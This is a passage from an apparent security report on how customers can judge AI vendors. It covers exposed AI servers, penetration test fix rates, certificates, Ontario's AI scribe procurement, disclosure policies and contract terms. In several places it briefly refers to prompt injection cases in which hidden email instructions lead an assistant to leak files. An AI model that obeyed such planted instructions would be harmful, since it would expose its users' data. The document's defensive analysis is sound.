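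The case for secure defaults rests only partly on that number, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. When a default is too strict, somebody complains that a feature is missing and an administrator turns it on, but a default that is too loose causes no visible problem, so nobody has a reason to check it until an attacker uses it. Strict defaults do have drawbacks. For example, an assistant that asks for approval at every step teaches people to click "yes" without reading, which removes most of the protection.

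Much of the disagreement is about whether the safe setting depends on facts that only the customer has. It clearly does for folder permissions and probably does for web search, but not for the Viewer role in Vertex AI, since it is hard to think of a customer who wants read-only users to control a machine. The argument that customers should configure settings themselves fails for the list of Google services that Unit 42 found, because customers couldn't edit it.

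Letting agents call one another falls somewhere in between. Some customers buy ServiceNow's product for that ability, but few would knowingly let an agent that reads strangers' tickets call one that can change any record. ServiceNow could ask administrators to assign each agent to a team when they publish it, which would take a minute and keep the feature available.

Vendors can also set different defaults for different customers. Microsoft, for example, leaves web search off for two groups of US government customers until an administrator turns it on. A bank or hospital could ask for the same stricter default in its contract, and the vendor would find it hard to argue that this was impractical.

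## Scans, test records and surveys of how many weaknesses get fixed

A configuration review can find a risky default in one product, but it can't show how many organisations leave such weaknesses unfixed. Researchers and security companies have tried to measure this by scanning the internet, analysing penetration test results and surveying security staff. Most of the figures come from companies that sell products or services to address these weaknesses.

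### AI servers that answer strangers

For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted AI services that anyone on the internet could reach. They used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 frameworks, which are programs for running language models or building applications on them. They searched for signs of each framework, such as its usual port number or the words "Ollama is running" in a reply. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services. Almost half ran Ollama, which lets people run downloaded models on their own computers.

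A reachable service may still be protected, so the researchers took a random sample of up to 384 services for each of 13 frameworks and sent requests without logging in. Ollama answered in 80 per cent of cases, Jupyter Notebook in 14 per cent and Open WebUI, a chat page often used with Ollama, in 0.5 per cent. Hou and colleagues give no overall share of services that answered, but weighting their results by the number of services found for each framework gives about 43 per cent. Ollama accounts for 94 per cent of those open services, and without it the share falls to about 5 per cent.

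The openness of AI servers in 2025 was therefore largely due to one program that requires no login unless its owner adds one. This supports the case for secure defaults, though some of the low rates may only mean that a framework's web page was public but the functions behind it were not.

On most of the open Ollama servers, a stranger could list the installed models and use them to generate text at the owner's expense. The function for deleting a model also responded on 28 per cent of the sampled servers, but the researchers sent only harmless requests, so this doesn't show that a deletion would have worked.

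The total is also a poor estimate of how many organisations are at risk. One domain name accounted for 6,206 services on two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues suspect that hosting companies were reusing prebuilt systems, and some of the services could be decoys like those Sysdig set up for Langflow. Many others probably belong to hobbyists.

The study also does not give the share of services running outdated AI software. Only nine of the 384 sampled Ollama servers returned their version when queried. However, the researchers found old versions of ordinary web server software in front of some services.

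### A later count by Censys

The closest 2026 equivalent to the 2025 study comes from Censys (2026), a company that scans all of IPv4, the older and main internet address system, and sells tools for finding exposed machines. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent from October 2025. This total is lower than the 2025 study's, but Censys used a different method and list of products, so comparing the two can't show whether exposure fell.

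Censys did manage to read the version on 89 per cent of the 113,926 servers it found running n8n, a workflow tool that, like Langflow, stores the keys to the systems it connects. Of those with a readable version, 76 per cent ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The share among all the n8n servers it found is between 68 per cent, if no server with a hidden version has such a flaw, and 79 per cent, if they all do.

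The median server was 103 releases behind, which is only about four months because n8n publishes new releases almost daily. Four months is still a long time for software with more than 80 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in nine months.

Censys also tracked upgrades to an older product, Cleo's file-transfer software, before and during attacks on it. Before October 2024, about 2 per cent of Cleo servers were upgraded in a typical month. The rate rose to 38 per cent after a critical flaw became public, and 63 per cent had upgraded by January, after a second fix and reports of attacks. Many owners could evidently update quickly but waited until they had an urgent reason.

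### Inferring a supplier's flaws from outside

For customers of a hosted service, the security of the vendor's servers matters more than that of n8n installations run by others. Black Kite (2026), which sells security ratings of suppliers, published a scan of 18,160 AI companies on 10 November 2026. According to *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026), the scan flagged a critical unpatched vulnerability at 34.2 per cent of the companies, or about 6,200.

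The scanner reads the software name and version number that many servers include in each reply. It looks up that version in a list of known flaws and flags the company if it finds a critical one. It doesn't try to exploit the flaw.

A scan can make a supplier look less secure than it is. The software maker may have backported a fix, adding it to an old version without changing the version number, or the flaw may affect only a feature the supplier has switched off. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's head of research, calls a flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole". eSecurity Planet's headline, *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026), omits that distinction.

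Version matching also misses flaws. Some servers hide their version, and a scanner relying on the wrong records would have marked Langflow 1.8.2 as fixed. An outside scan mostly reaches websites and other public machines, so it may find a supplier's old web server but reveal nothing about the AI product. It can't find a prompt injection flaw like EchoLeak.

Black Kite checked its flags for one flaw, Rapid Reset, more thoroughly. The flaw lets attackers knock a service offline, but only if a web protocol called HTTP/2 is on. Black Kite had flagged 2,902 companies by version matching, and it then checked whether they had HTTP/2 on. It couldn't check 880 of them because they were behind delivery networks that hide the original server. Of the other 2,022, it confirmed that 963 were exposed, fewer than half, and cleared 1,059.

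If the same proportion applied to the headline figure, it would fall from 34.2 per cent to about 16 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because Dikbiyik described Rapid Reset as a stricter case than the others, and a company with several flagged flaws is exposed if even one is real.

Black Kite's second figure is the 9.8 per cent of suppliers with a flaw in the KEV catalogue. For Rapid Reset, it counted only confirmed cases, but the flaw still affected more than half of those suppliers. Rapid Reset doesn't expose data, and leaving it out lowers the figure to 5.5 per cent, which is probably more useful to a customer worried about stolen files.

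Dikbiyik said that some insurers refuse to cover companies below a certain Black Kite score, so a supplier could lose its insurance because of an unchecked flag. Black Kite also recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers, a service it sells. However, it has been fairly open about the limits of its method, and the Rapid Reset check made Black Kite's own results look less alarming.

Even perfect monitoring would miss some routes into a supplier. In March 2026, attackers released a tampered version of the LiteLLM gateway that was available for only 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies data for training AI, later reported a breach that came from installing this release rather than from missing an update.

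### What happens after a penetration test

Penetration test records avoid much of this guesswork because a tester has examined the product and someone has recorded whether the owner fixed each finding. The largest published set covering AI comes from Cobalt, which sells such tests.

The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt removed details that could identify its clients and gave the records to Cyentia, a research firm, for independent analysis. Cobalt is therefore less likely to have picked the statistics that suit it, but the analysis still relies on Cobalt's choice of clients, its testers' severity ratings and its records of what was fixed.

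| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI findings rated high risk | 32% | 32% |
| Share of all findings rated high risk | 13% | 12% |
| Share of high-risk AI findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| Share of all findings resolved | 48% | 52% |

The 2025 figures come from SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* (2025). In both years, AI tests had the lowest resolution rate for serious findings of any type of test. In 2025, the rate was above 75 per cent for APIs and was 68 per cent for cloud systems.

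The high-risk share doesn't show that AI products have more serious flaws than other products, because testers may report fewer trivial faults in AI products. Suppose a test of an ordinary website produces 25 findings, three of them serious, and a test of a chatbot produces nine, also with three serious. The high-risk share is 12 per cent for the website and 33 per cent for the chatbot, although both have three serious flaws.

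The rise from 21 to 38 per cent is encouraging but hard to interpret. Most AI tests are recent, so in 2025 many clients had had little time to respond, and some of those findings may since have been resolved. Clients may also have become better at fixing AI flaws. Neither Cyentia's summary nor Cobalt's announcement gives the number of AI tests, so the size of the random error is unknown.

### Whether the customer could have fixed it

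In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low rate largely to flaws in the models themselves, which security staff "often cannot fix directly". Many of Cobalt's clients are adding AI to their own software, usually with another company's model. If Ollmann is right, customers who buy that software often have to wait for its vendor to get a fix from the model's vendor.

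This is probably part of the answer, but the published figures don't separate flaws in the model from flaws in the application. Ollmann gave a more mixed account a year earlier. He told SC Media that clients depended entirely on the model's supplier for updates, but also that many findings were old kinds of application flaw. Clients can fix those flaws, which he said included failing to check the model's inputs and outputs.

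A rough calculation also casts doubt on the simple explanation. Suppose clients fixed 75 per cent of the flaws in their own code, as they did for APIs, and none of the flaws in the model. A resolution rate of 21 per cent would then mean that 72 per cent of serious AI findings were in the model, and a rate of 38 per cent would mean that 49 per cent were. The model's share seems unlikely to have fallen that much in one year, so clients could probably have fixed some of the findings left unresolved in the 2025 report.

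The resolution rate also depends on how testers word their findings. If a client removes an assistant's sending tool after a test, a finding worded as "the assistant can send contracts to outsiders" is fixed, but one worded as "the model follows instructions in emails" may stay open for years.

Other findings stay open because someone decided not to fix them. Poireault (2026), in *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched*, reports a survey by the software company Chainguard in which larger companies struggled to patch because of business priorities and the disruption patching would cause, neither of which depends on who owns the model.

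### Executives and practitioners disagree

Cobalt's report also includes a survey by Emerald Research of 450 security leaders and practitioners. Among top executives, 57 per cent said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, compared with 15 per cent of practitioners.

The two groups may have worked for different organisations, which could explain some of the gap between their answers. But the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it, and the test records fit the practitioners' answers better. In the 2025 report, about three-quarters of organisations aimed to fix flaws within two weeks, but the median time to fix serious flaws was 37 days.

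The person who signs a vendor's security assurances to a customer is more likely to be an executive than an engineer who installs patches. The executive may sincerely believe a figure that the engineers would dispute.

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that 86 per cent of the organisations surveyed deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75 per cent ranked third-party software as a top risk. One in five reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 37 per cent were unsure or preferred not to answer, so the true share could be much higher.

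### Verizon's figures for known exploited flaws

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on data from security companies, insurers, police forces and others, provides a comparison with software in general. According to CyberScoop, the report used data covering more than 13,000 organisations and found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, far longer than the three days that CISA now allows federal agencies for the most urgent flaws.

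That figure counts only the flaws that organisations had fully fixed. They had partly fixed another 58 per cent and left 16 per cent untouched, according to Blizine (2026), a technology news site. An organisation that patches 99 of its 100 affected machines has apparently only partly fixed the flaw.

The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion of the underlying records, and its own analysis counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and that 9 per cent remained open in the long run.

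The two results are compatible. If each machine has a 91 per cent chance of getting the patch, independently of the others, the chance that 14 affected machines all get it is 0.91^14, or about 27 per cent. Real machines aren't independent, but the example shows how most machines can be patched while most organisations still have at least one unpatched machine, which may be enough for an attacker.

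Abbasi blames the worse results in 2025 on volume. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, but the number of cases grew by 78 per cent in a year. Abbasi recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the volume has probably grown since.

### Why some figures look so much worse

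Other reports give figures that seem to show almost no flaws being fixed. The figure in the title of Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026) comes from a report by Orca Security, a cloud security company. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the scanning company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86 to 97 per cent of open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old.

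The Detectify figure counts only flaws that are still open, which makes companies look slower to fix flaws than they are. Suppose a company finds ten flaws a month, fixes nine of them within a week and never fixes the tenth. After five years it has 60 flaws that it never fixed, plus about two that it is about to fix. Roughly 92 per cent of its open flaws are more than 90 days old, although it fixes 90 per cent of all flaws within a week.

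Orca's figure may have a similar cause. If an alert disappears once somebody installs the patch, nearly all the remaining alerts will be for unpatched flaws, however well the company patches. A customer who sees such a percentage should ask whether the total includes the flaws that were fixed.

### How the sources compare

| Source | Population | What it counted | Main weakness for an AI customer |
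|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Public servers running 15 AI frameworks | Replies to requests without a login | Includes hobbyists and possibly decoys |
| Censys | Public servers running AI software | Servers found and, for n8n, their versions | A vulnerable version may be safe as configured |
| Black Kite | AI companies, most of them small | Matches between versions and known flaws | Mostly unconfirmed, and may not concern the AI product |
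| Cobalt and Cyentia | Organisations that pay for tests | Testers' findings and recorded repairs | Leaves out organisations that never test |
| Verizon | Over 13,000 organisations of all kinds | KEV flaws fixed on every machine | Not specific to AI |

These populations barely overlap, so nobody can average the results into one rate for AI products. All the sources except the university study come from companies that gain if readers worry about unfixed flaws. That doesn't necessarily make the numbers wrong, but it probably affects which ones reach the headlines. Cobalt and Qualys may understate the problem, because organisations that pay for tests and scanners are likely to be more careful than those that don't.

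The sources provide little information about large hosted assistants. Hou et al. and Censys counted software that people run themselves, and Verizon's measure covers only KEV flaws. Microsoft's handling of the Copilot audit log flaw would not appear in any of these statistics.

The sources agree that available fixes often go unused for weeks or months. They also suggest that many flaws at AI companies are ordinary. Dikbiyik said so of the suppliers Black Kite scanned, and Ma and colleagues found the same in vulnerability records. Cobalt's fix rate for AI rose while Verizon's fell, but Cobalt's covers serious findings from AI tests, and Verizon's covers flaws known to have been attacked in all kinds of software.

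The differences between organisations are larger than any of these trends. In Cobalt's records, the best teams fixed half of their serious findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth took 249 days. An industry average therefore says little about a particular vendor. Cyentia Institute recommends asking for this half-life, the time an organisation takes to fix half of its high-risk findings. Customers of an AI product should ask for a separate half-life for AI findings, how many of those findings are still open, and whether the vendor closed the rest by changing the model, restricting what it can do, or accepting the risk.

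## Certificates, audits and disclosure policies as evidence of a vendor's security

When a customer asks how quickly a vendor fixes serious flaws, the vendor may reply with a certificate. Certificates and audit reports mostly describe how a company manages security, such as who approves access to its servers and how it responds to incidents. A company can do this well and still sell an AI assistant that leaks files to anyone who sends it a specially written email.

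### What each certificate examines

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is an auditor's report on whether a vendor's chosen security controls worked over a period, commonly six or twelve months. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, such as requiring a manager to approve every new administrator account. The auditor, an independent accountant, checks a sample of the accounts created in that period and reports any missing approvals as exceptions. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. The security criteria always apply, and the vendor decides whether to add those for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy.

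The vendor also decides which products the report covers, and it can leave out its suppliers' controls. If an AI feature runs on another company's model, the customer may need a second report from that company. The report lists controls that the vendor expects its customers to operate, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave.

ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A certified company has a process for finding its risks, deciding how to treat them and reviewing the results. The company chooses what this process covers and states which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies. ISO 42001, published in 2023, requires a similar process for AI, including an assessment of how an AI system could affect people. A company can hold an ISO 42001 certificate while knowing that its model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, provided it has assessed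 the risk and recorded what it decided to do.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI in 2025. Its 243 control objectives cover AI in more detail than SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and some concern attacks on models. At the first level, the vendor publishes its answers to a questionnaire about itself. At launch, the second level also required an ISO 42001 certificate.

| | What the examiner checks | Who chooses the scope | Whether anyone has to attack the AI |
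|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Samples showing whether listed controls worked over a period | Vendor | No |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company runs a process for managing security risks | Vendor, within the certifier's rules | No |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company runs a process for managing AI risks | Vendor, within the certifier's rules | No |
| STAR for AI | First level: the vendor's own answers. Second level: also an ISO 42001 audit | Vendor | No |

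Many SOC 2 reports mention a yearly penetration test, because the criteria list such tests as one way to check controls. The auditor normally confirms that the test took place and that someone followed up on the findings, but the test may not have covered the model.

SOC 2 may soon deal with AI more directly. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revision to cover AI. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports a separate proposal on how vendors describe their systems. That proposal could matter as much to AI customers, who need to know whether the description includes the model and its connectors.

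The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Business risk" could cover much besides security, so a customer offered this certificate should ask whether testers attacked the product, which connectors were on and how many attempts the testers made.

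### How Ontario bought AI note-taking tools for doctors

The Ontario audit that found the browser gap in Copilot Chat also examined how the province chose its AI scribes, which record a doctor's conversation with a patient and write the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the competition in consultation with the health organisations OntarioMD and Ontario Health. It approved 20 vendors for doctors and hospitals to buy from.

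Bidders had to provide security documents or say when they could. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no SOC report, ISO 27001 certificate or HITRUST certificate (a security certification common in health care). Five had submitted no threat or privacy assessments. All 20 had declared that they kept the necessary documents, and Supply Ontario largely relied on such declarations.

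When a vendor did send a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it listed any exceptions, but not whether it included the controls they would expect for AI risks. This omission is serious because an auditor can report exceptions only to controls the vendor has listed. If a scribe's vendor lists no control over who can read the recordings it sends to a model supplier, its report can be free of exceptions on that subject. The evaluators also accepted vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada.

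The scoring made these gaps easy to overlook. Bidders needed 371 of 530 points. System security accounted for 93, including 20 for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder that scored zero on security, note accuracy and bias controls could still have met the threshold with 407 points.

The approved vendors may all have scored better than that. On average they earned 55 of the 93 security points, but only 7 of the 20 for SOC 2 reports. The audit also reports no leak from an approved scribe. The breach it describes, at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, involved an unapproved tool used by a former employee. The tool recorded patient details discussed at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

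Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give security, accuracy and bias more weight. It argued that the weight was appropriate when the scored criteria were considered together with the mandatory ones, which bidders had to meet before receiving any points. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and said that all current scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 Type 2 report. It also said that evaluators would fully assess the reports in future software purchases, and that it would consider making them mandatory "where feasible".

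Its argument about weight has some merit, since a requirement that can exclude a bidder matters more than a few points. But bidders passed the mandatory stage just by attesting that they complied, so it added little evidence. Minimum scores will probably help more than heavier weights, as long as someone reads the reports behind them.

Supply Ontario tested the scribes' accuracy directly by giving every vendor the same two simulated consultations. Medical evaluators found errors in the notes from all 20 approved scribes, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. A certificate about management would not have revealed these errors. The audit describes no comparable test of the scribes' security. Vendors could also have cheated on the accuracy test, because they produced the notes on their own and could have run the recordings several times before choosing what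 to submit. The auditor recommended live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to consider them.

### The accusations against Delve

Ontario's evaluators could at least assume that the audit reports they received were genuine. That assumption may not hold for reports obtained through Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In March 2026, an anonymous group accused Delve of producing fake evidence and using audit firms that approved reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The group consisted of former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, and said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

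Delve denied the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company replied that independent auditors, not Delve, were responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The Tech (2026), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's student newspaper, quotes Delve co-founder Kaushik as saying that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

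No regulator or court is known to have ruled on the accusations, so it remains unproven that Delve fabricated anything. But the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which another founder described as "parting ways". AIChief reports that LiteLLM, the company behind the AI gateway of that name, dropped Delve and said it would find its own auditor. LiteLLM later announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report.

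A Type 2 report covers a particular period, so LiteLLM's new report doesn't show customers who relied on the earlier one how well the controls worked back then. Microsoft's repair of Copilot's audit log left customers with similar uncertainty about the time before the repair.

TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled the certifications of Context AI, an AI start-up that had just disclosed a security incident. Companies with careful auditors also suffer breaches, so neither this incident nor the tampering with LiteLLM's software shows that a certificate was false.

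The AICPA's response addressed the wider problem and named no company. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that some audit firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms. If a firm uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, its work does not meet professional standards. Accounting firms review one another's work, and the AICPA warned reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file often won't reveal this repetition. Where the risk seems high, the AICPA suggested comparing several files, often about five, from different partners in the firm.

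A copied report can look normal on its own, and a customer usually sees only one report from each vendor. A customer with many vendors could compare reports from the same audit firm. Others can check whether the report describes the actual product. If its description of an AI scribe's controls would fit a payroll company equally well, the customer should ask the vendor and the auditor how they adapted it to the product.

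### What 264 AI vendors say about outside reports

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Copilot audit log flaw, so a vendor's willingness to hear from such researchers is useful evidence about its security. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules for how people can report weaknesses and how it handles the reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories.

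The researchers searched for each vendor's policy through search engines, in a directory of machine-readable security contacts, and on the main bug bounty platforms, which pay finders on vendors' behalf. They then checked the vendor's own website. For 96 vendors, or 36 per cent, they found no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40 per cent offered money for valid reports, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8 per cent gave only a contact. The researchers may have missed some channels, but someone who had just found a flaw would probably have missed them too.

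Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws. Suppliers of models did much better than average, with 48 per cent mentioning them and only 8 per cent lacking a reporting channel. Of the vendors of data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel. The researchers then counted how often policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular flaws:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
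|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing limits on what a user may do | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own safety rules | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report a 71 per cent acceptance rate for prompt injection, which could give a customer false comfort. Only ten of 264 vendors accept it in their policies, and nearly all the others neither accept nor exclude it.

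A vendor whose disclosure policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, an AI programming tool, has such a policy, yet its maker patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. The study covers only published rules, so it can't show how vendors treat the reports they get. It also leaves out private reward programmes, whose scope only invited researchers can see.

Some vendors explained their exclusions. Eight wanted proof of real impact, seven said the supposed flaw was expected model behavior, and five wanted a reproducible problem. Four accepted the risk as low. Two, including OpenAI, said such flaws could not be patched directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible.

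Google's point about sessions is a good reason to treat jailbreaks separately, since users who get their own chatbot to swear haven't stolen anything, but it doesn't apply to an instruction hidden in a stranger's email. The demand for reproducibility is harder to defend when an attack works only some of the time. The email that leaked contracts in the worked example would probably have failed if the vendor had tried it only once. Vendors could instead ask how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked.

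A vendor may understandably decline to pay for every example of a flaw it cannot patch directly. It should still provide somewhere to report such flaws, because customers can turn off a connector or restrict a permission in response. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, send these reports to a separate, unpaid channel, which seems a reasonable compromise if somebody reads them and tells affected customers.

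### Reporting flaws safely and to everyone affected

A researcher who wants to report a flaw may have broken the vendor's terms of service to find it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed three changes for general-purpose AI systems. Researchers would submit standardised reports and follow agreed rules for testing. Vendors would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it might affect.

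A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to punish researchers. Without one, a vendor can suspend a tester's account or threaten to sue, which may be enough to stop a university researcher with no legal budget. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18 per cent of the others. Overall, roughly a fifth of the 264 vendors offered one.

Vendors could reasonably object that a criminal would also claim to be doing research. The usual answer is to protect only testers who meet conditions like those in Microsoft's testing rules and give the vendor time to repair the flaw. Even then, the protection binds only the vendor that offers it, so it can't stop a prosecutor or another company from acting, and the vendor generally decides whether the tester acted in good faith.

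The coordination centre would help because, as the attack contests showed, one flaw can affect several vendors' products. A finder who tells one vendor has no practical way to tell the rest, and may not know whose model a product uses. Piao and colleagues suggest that vendors of AI applications either forward reports to their model supplier or name the supplier so that researchers can contact it. However, a centre would hold a valuable collection of unrepaired flaws, so it would need strong security and strict limits on who receives each report.

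### Contract terms that produce evidence

If customers can put vendor duties into the contract, they don't have to wait for vendors to adopt better policies. The wording of a contract term largely determines whether it produces useful information.

| Term | Useful wording | Weaker wording, and what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of flaws | Tell the customer about every flaw that could have exposed its data or damaged its logs, including flaws already fixed on the vendor's servers, with the dates of exposure | "Notify of breaches" misses flaws that nobody is known to have exploited; "notify of CVEs" misses those without a number |
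| Repair times | A number of days from when the vendor first learns of the flaw, with regular figures on how many repairs met the deadline | "Promptly", or a period that starts only when the vendor confirms the flaw |
| Test rights | Repeated attacks allowed in a trial tenant with the customer's own settings, with the model supplier's consent | A "right to audit" that turns out to mean reading documents |
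| Outside tests | A summary giving the tester, dates, product version, connectors, number of attempts and findings still open | A letter confirming that a test took place |
| Changes | Notice before the vendor replaces the model, adds a tool or loosens a default | A changelog published afterwards |

The suggested notice term would have required Microsoft to tell the customer about the Copilot audit log flaw, but a term that depended on a CVE number or evidence of theft would not have.

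When a contract sets a repair deadline for prompt injection, a vendor can promise to block the path to harm and tell the customer how it did so, but it cannot honestly promise to make the model immune within 30 days. A 90-day deadline might not have sped up Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, but it would have contractually required Microsoft to warn customers by a set date.

Large customers have the best chance of getting such terms. In its competition, Ontario awarded up to 53 points to vendors that accepted the province's standard contract, more than twice as many as for a SOC 2 report, and deducted points for each change they requested. A government that put the right to test and to be told of flaws into its standard contract could use the same method to discourage vendors from striking out those terms.

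A small company buying ten licences will usually have to accept the vendor's terms, but it can still ask for whatever the vendor already gives other customers. For instance, EU rules require financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of access, inspection and audit, so a vendor that sells such services to European banks has probably already drafted these terms. The customer also has to use the rights and reports it obtains. Ontario's scribe vendors must now send a report every year, but that will achieve little if evaluators again check only the date and the list of exceptions.

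### Reporting duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes reporting duties that apply whatever the contract says. They took effect on 11 September 2026 and cover manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which means software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents on a similar timetable, but have longer to submit the final report.

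These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and are not published automatically. Most usefully for a customer, the manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

Whether the Act covers a hosted AI service depends on how people use it. The Act covers remote data processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed that processing or is responsible for its design. An AI feature in an installed office program would probably qualify, because the feature stops working without the vendor's servers. A chatbot that people use only through a website probably would not, because there is no separate product for the servers to support. Many vendors sell the same assistant as an installed app and through a website, so the Act may cover only the app.

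If a software vendor sends its users' questions to another company's general-purpose model, it is debatable whether the model counts as part of the vendor's product, because the other company may have designed it without the vendor's involvement. Self-hosted software that a company sells is a much simpler case, although open-source projects with no commercial activity are largely exempt.

Even where the reporting rules apply, they require evidence of exploitation. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, so a similar flaw today would not trigger a report on that basis. From 11 December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, once a security update is available. This could narrow the gap for AI features inside installed software. Vendors may argue that a server-side fix is not an update made available to users, an issue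 that matters a great deal to Copilot's customers.

Other EU laws cover hosted services but focus on incidents. Under the NIS2 directive, cloud providers must report significant incidents to the authorities and, where appropriate, to their customers. Data protection law requires a vendor that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. A flaw that exposed data without any sign of a breach may fall outside both laws.

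### Why vendors hold back detail

Vendors have sound reasons not to disclose everything. A full penetration test report explains how to reproduce each finding, and some findings may still be open. If a vendor sends the report to a thousand customers, an attacker needs to break into only one to get it. Details about guardrails can also help attackers, as filters' confidence scores helped Nasr and colleagues.

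Reports can also contain information that belongs to other people, such as a model supplier's confidential design or another customer's data. Vendors normally share SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement for similar reasons. Separate audits for every customer would also be costly, and SOC 2 reports exist partly so that a vendor can undergo one examination instead. A vendor's lawyers may also worry that an admitted weakness will come up in a later lawsuit, although withholding information for that reason protects the vendor and not the customer.

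Most of these reasons apply only to the instructions for an attack and don't justify withholding the date of a test, the version tested, the number of serious findings or how many remain open. If a customer has a strong need for more detail, such as a hospital that sends patient records to an AI scribe, the vendor can let the customer's security staff read the full report without keeping a copy. A vendor that won't disclose even the dates and counts may not have had a test done.

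### What would have to be false

The table compares how each item of evidence could mislead a customer about the claim that a stranger's email can't make an assistant send out the customer's files. It starts with the evidence most likely to mislead, though the order is a matter of judgement.

| Evidence | What would have to be false for it to mislead |
|---|---|
| Vendor's statement or completed questionnaire | The vendor's own belief, or its honesty |
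| ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certificate | That the certified process covers this product and led to a good decision about this risk |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | That the listed controls include one that would stop the email, or that the auditor really tested it |
| Disclosure policy and a record of published fixes | That skilled people looked for this flaw, and that the vendor published what they reported |
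| Summary of an outside test | That the testers were skilled and independent, and used a similar version, settings and connectors |
| Customer's own repeated attacks | That real attackers will do no better than the testers, and that the product hasn't changed since |
| Customer's check that the assistant has no way to send anything out | That the customer found every way out, including images and links |

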